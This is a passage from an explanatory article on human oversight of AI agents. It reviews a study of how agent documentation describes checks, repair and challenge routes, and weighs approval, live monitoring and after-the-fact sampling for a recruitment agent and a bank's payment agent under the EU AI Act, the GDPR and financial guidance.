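Shi and DiFranzo describe a "reduced-supervision paradox", in which an agent becomes more useful as people watch it less, but holding anyone to account then depends more on the software and procedures that replace human supervision. If those procedures only record what happened, users and affected people must do the checking afterwards, when they may no longer be able to change anything.

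They examined 63 documents about agents to see how much the public can learn about such procedures. Of these, 46 were research papers, and the others were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

| What the document clearly described | Documents (of 63) |
|---|---|
| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 |
| Monitoring or records of its actions | 37 |
| A check placed before a consequential action | 6 |
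| A reviewer independent of the agent | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 |

Only one document clearly described a way to challenge an action, and it was about AI design in general rather than a working agent. Thirty documents clearly described effects on third parties, so developers and researchers often know that an agent can affect people who never used it. They rarely explain how those people would find out about an action or get it corrected.

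The study can't show that companies lack these safeguards. One person did the coding, the selection favoured technically detailed documents, and there is little reason for a research paper about tool use to describe a complaints process. Many documents were also vague about the safeguards. For example, 40 mentioned some kind of check without making clear when it happened or what it covered.

The argument about records is stronger than the count. A company could log all 2,000 of the recruitment agent's actions and still be unable to say who may stop a letter or reopen a case. Shi and DiFranzo would follow a single action through seven stages: permission, action, record, check before the effect, independent validation, repair and challenge. For the applicant with the overlooked forklift licence, the process might fail at the challenge stage if his letter has no reference number and only a no-reply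 address, and more logging wouldn't fix that.

They also don't ask for a person at every stage. They accept automated checks for low-stakes, reversible actions, but would require stronger evidence and more independent review the harder an action is to repair. A company can therefore reduce human involvement and still avoid the paradox, but it has to build the repair and challenge routes first.

### What the Commission's advisers recommend

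Two groups that advise the European Commission, one on science and the other on ethics, published a joint statement on 16 November 2026. Their statement, *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism), recommends letting lower-risk applications advance faster and applying stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards to "high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult-to-reverse deployments".

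The word "or" makes this statement broader than Article 14, which covers only high-risk systems. A coding agent that can delete customer records would need stronger oversight because it is autonomous and the deletion may be irreversible, even if the AI Act doesn't class it as high-risk. The statement also supports the stricter reading of Article 14, under which more autonomy calls for more oversight.

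The advisers ask for testing and safeguards alongside oversight. A company could strengthen all three without having people approve more actions, so the advisers aren't necessarily asking for more approvals. Their advice isn't binding, and the statement's promise to protect human agency can be read in different ways. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) asks whether such a promise refers to the operator, the overseer or the person the system acts upon. For example, a recruiter may be able to override a hiring system when the applicants can't.

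### Three arrangements under three sets of rules

No court seems to have decided how much human involvement an AI agent needs under these rules, and Article 14 doesn't apply to recruitment until December 2027. The table therefore gives reasoned interpretations of the rules, which a court or regulator could reject. The payment agent belongs to a bank and pays invoices from the bank's suppliers. The financial guidance isn't binding, so "met" there means only that the arrangement fits its recommendations.

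| Arrangement | Article 14: recruitment agent | Article 22 of the GDPR: recruitment agent | Financial guidance: payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of consequential actions | Met, if the recruiter has the CVs, enough time, and the power to override single cases and stop the run | Met where she reads a CV and really decides; unsettled for the 280 people she rejects as a batch | Met, if the bank bases its approval triggers on risk |
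| Live monitoring with a stop | Unsettled: the article requires both, but she must also be able to override a single decision in time | Unmet, unless an exception applies and applicants can get a human review | Met for small payments to known accounts; unmet for high-risk payments |
| Prior limits with later sampling | Unmet on the likelier reading, because nobody can intervene during the run | Unmet, unless an exception applies and applicants can get a human review | Unsettled: it depends on how much the bank could lose before anyone looks |

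Live monitoring would have a good chance of satisfying Article 14 if the mail system held each letter for two days and showed the recruiter the reasons for the decision. Checking a sample later could satisfy it only if the "period of use" means the months in which the employer uses the agent, and the stop-button requirement makes that reading doubtful.

Monitoring and sampling do little to satisfy Article 22 because neither gives every applicant a human decision. A recruiter who watches for unusual patterns is judging the run as a whole, and one who samples 60 CVs the next morning decides only about those 60 people. Sampling also doesn't replace the right to human review, because the recruiter chooses which files to open, while the right belongs to the applicant. UK law would usually allow either arrangement with the required safeguards.

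The payment agent has the best case for less human involvement. Suppose it handles 3,000 invoices a month, and 2,900 of them are for less than €5,000 and go to accounts the bank already knows. If staff spend ten minutes on each invoice, checking only the other 100 takes about 17 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 3,000. The FSB wants firms to set risk-based triggers for approval, and requiring approval only for those 100 seems to fit that well. If unapproved payments are capped at €50,000 per day and reviewed every five working days, the bank can lose at most €250,000 on them between reviews, as long as the cap works. Its managers can decide whether that is acceptable. No similar figure exists for the recruitment agent, whose mistakes make other people miss out on jobs.

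The employer can combine the arrangements, and probably should to comply with Article 14. A recruiter could approve the borderline cases, hold the letters for two days, watch for faults and sample the rest. Article 22 would still apply to the 280 people she rejects as a batch. She would have to read their CVs, which would take another 47 hours, or the employer would need an exception. Consent is a doubtful exception in recruitment, since an applicant who needs the job can hardly refuse. If the employer can show that automated rejection is necessary for the contract, it can offer a human review on request. Thirty requests at ten minutes each would take the recruiter five hours.
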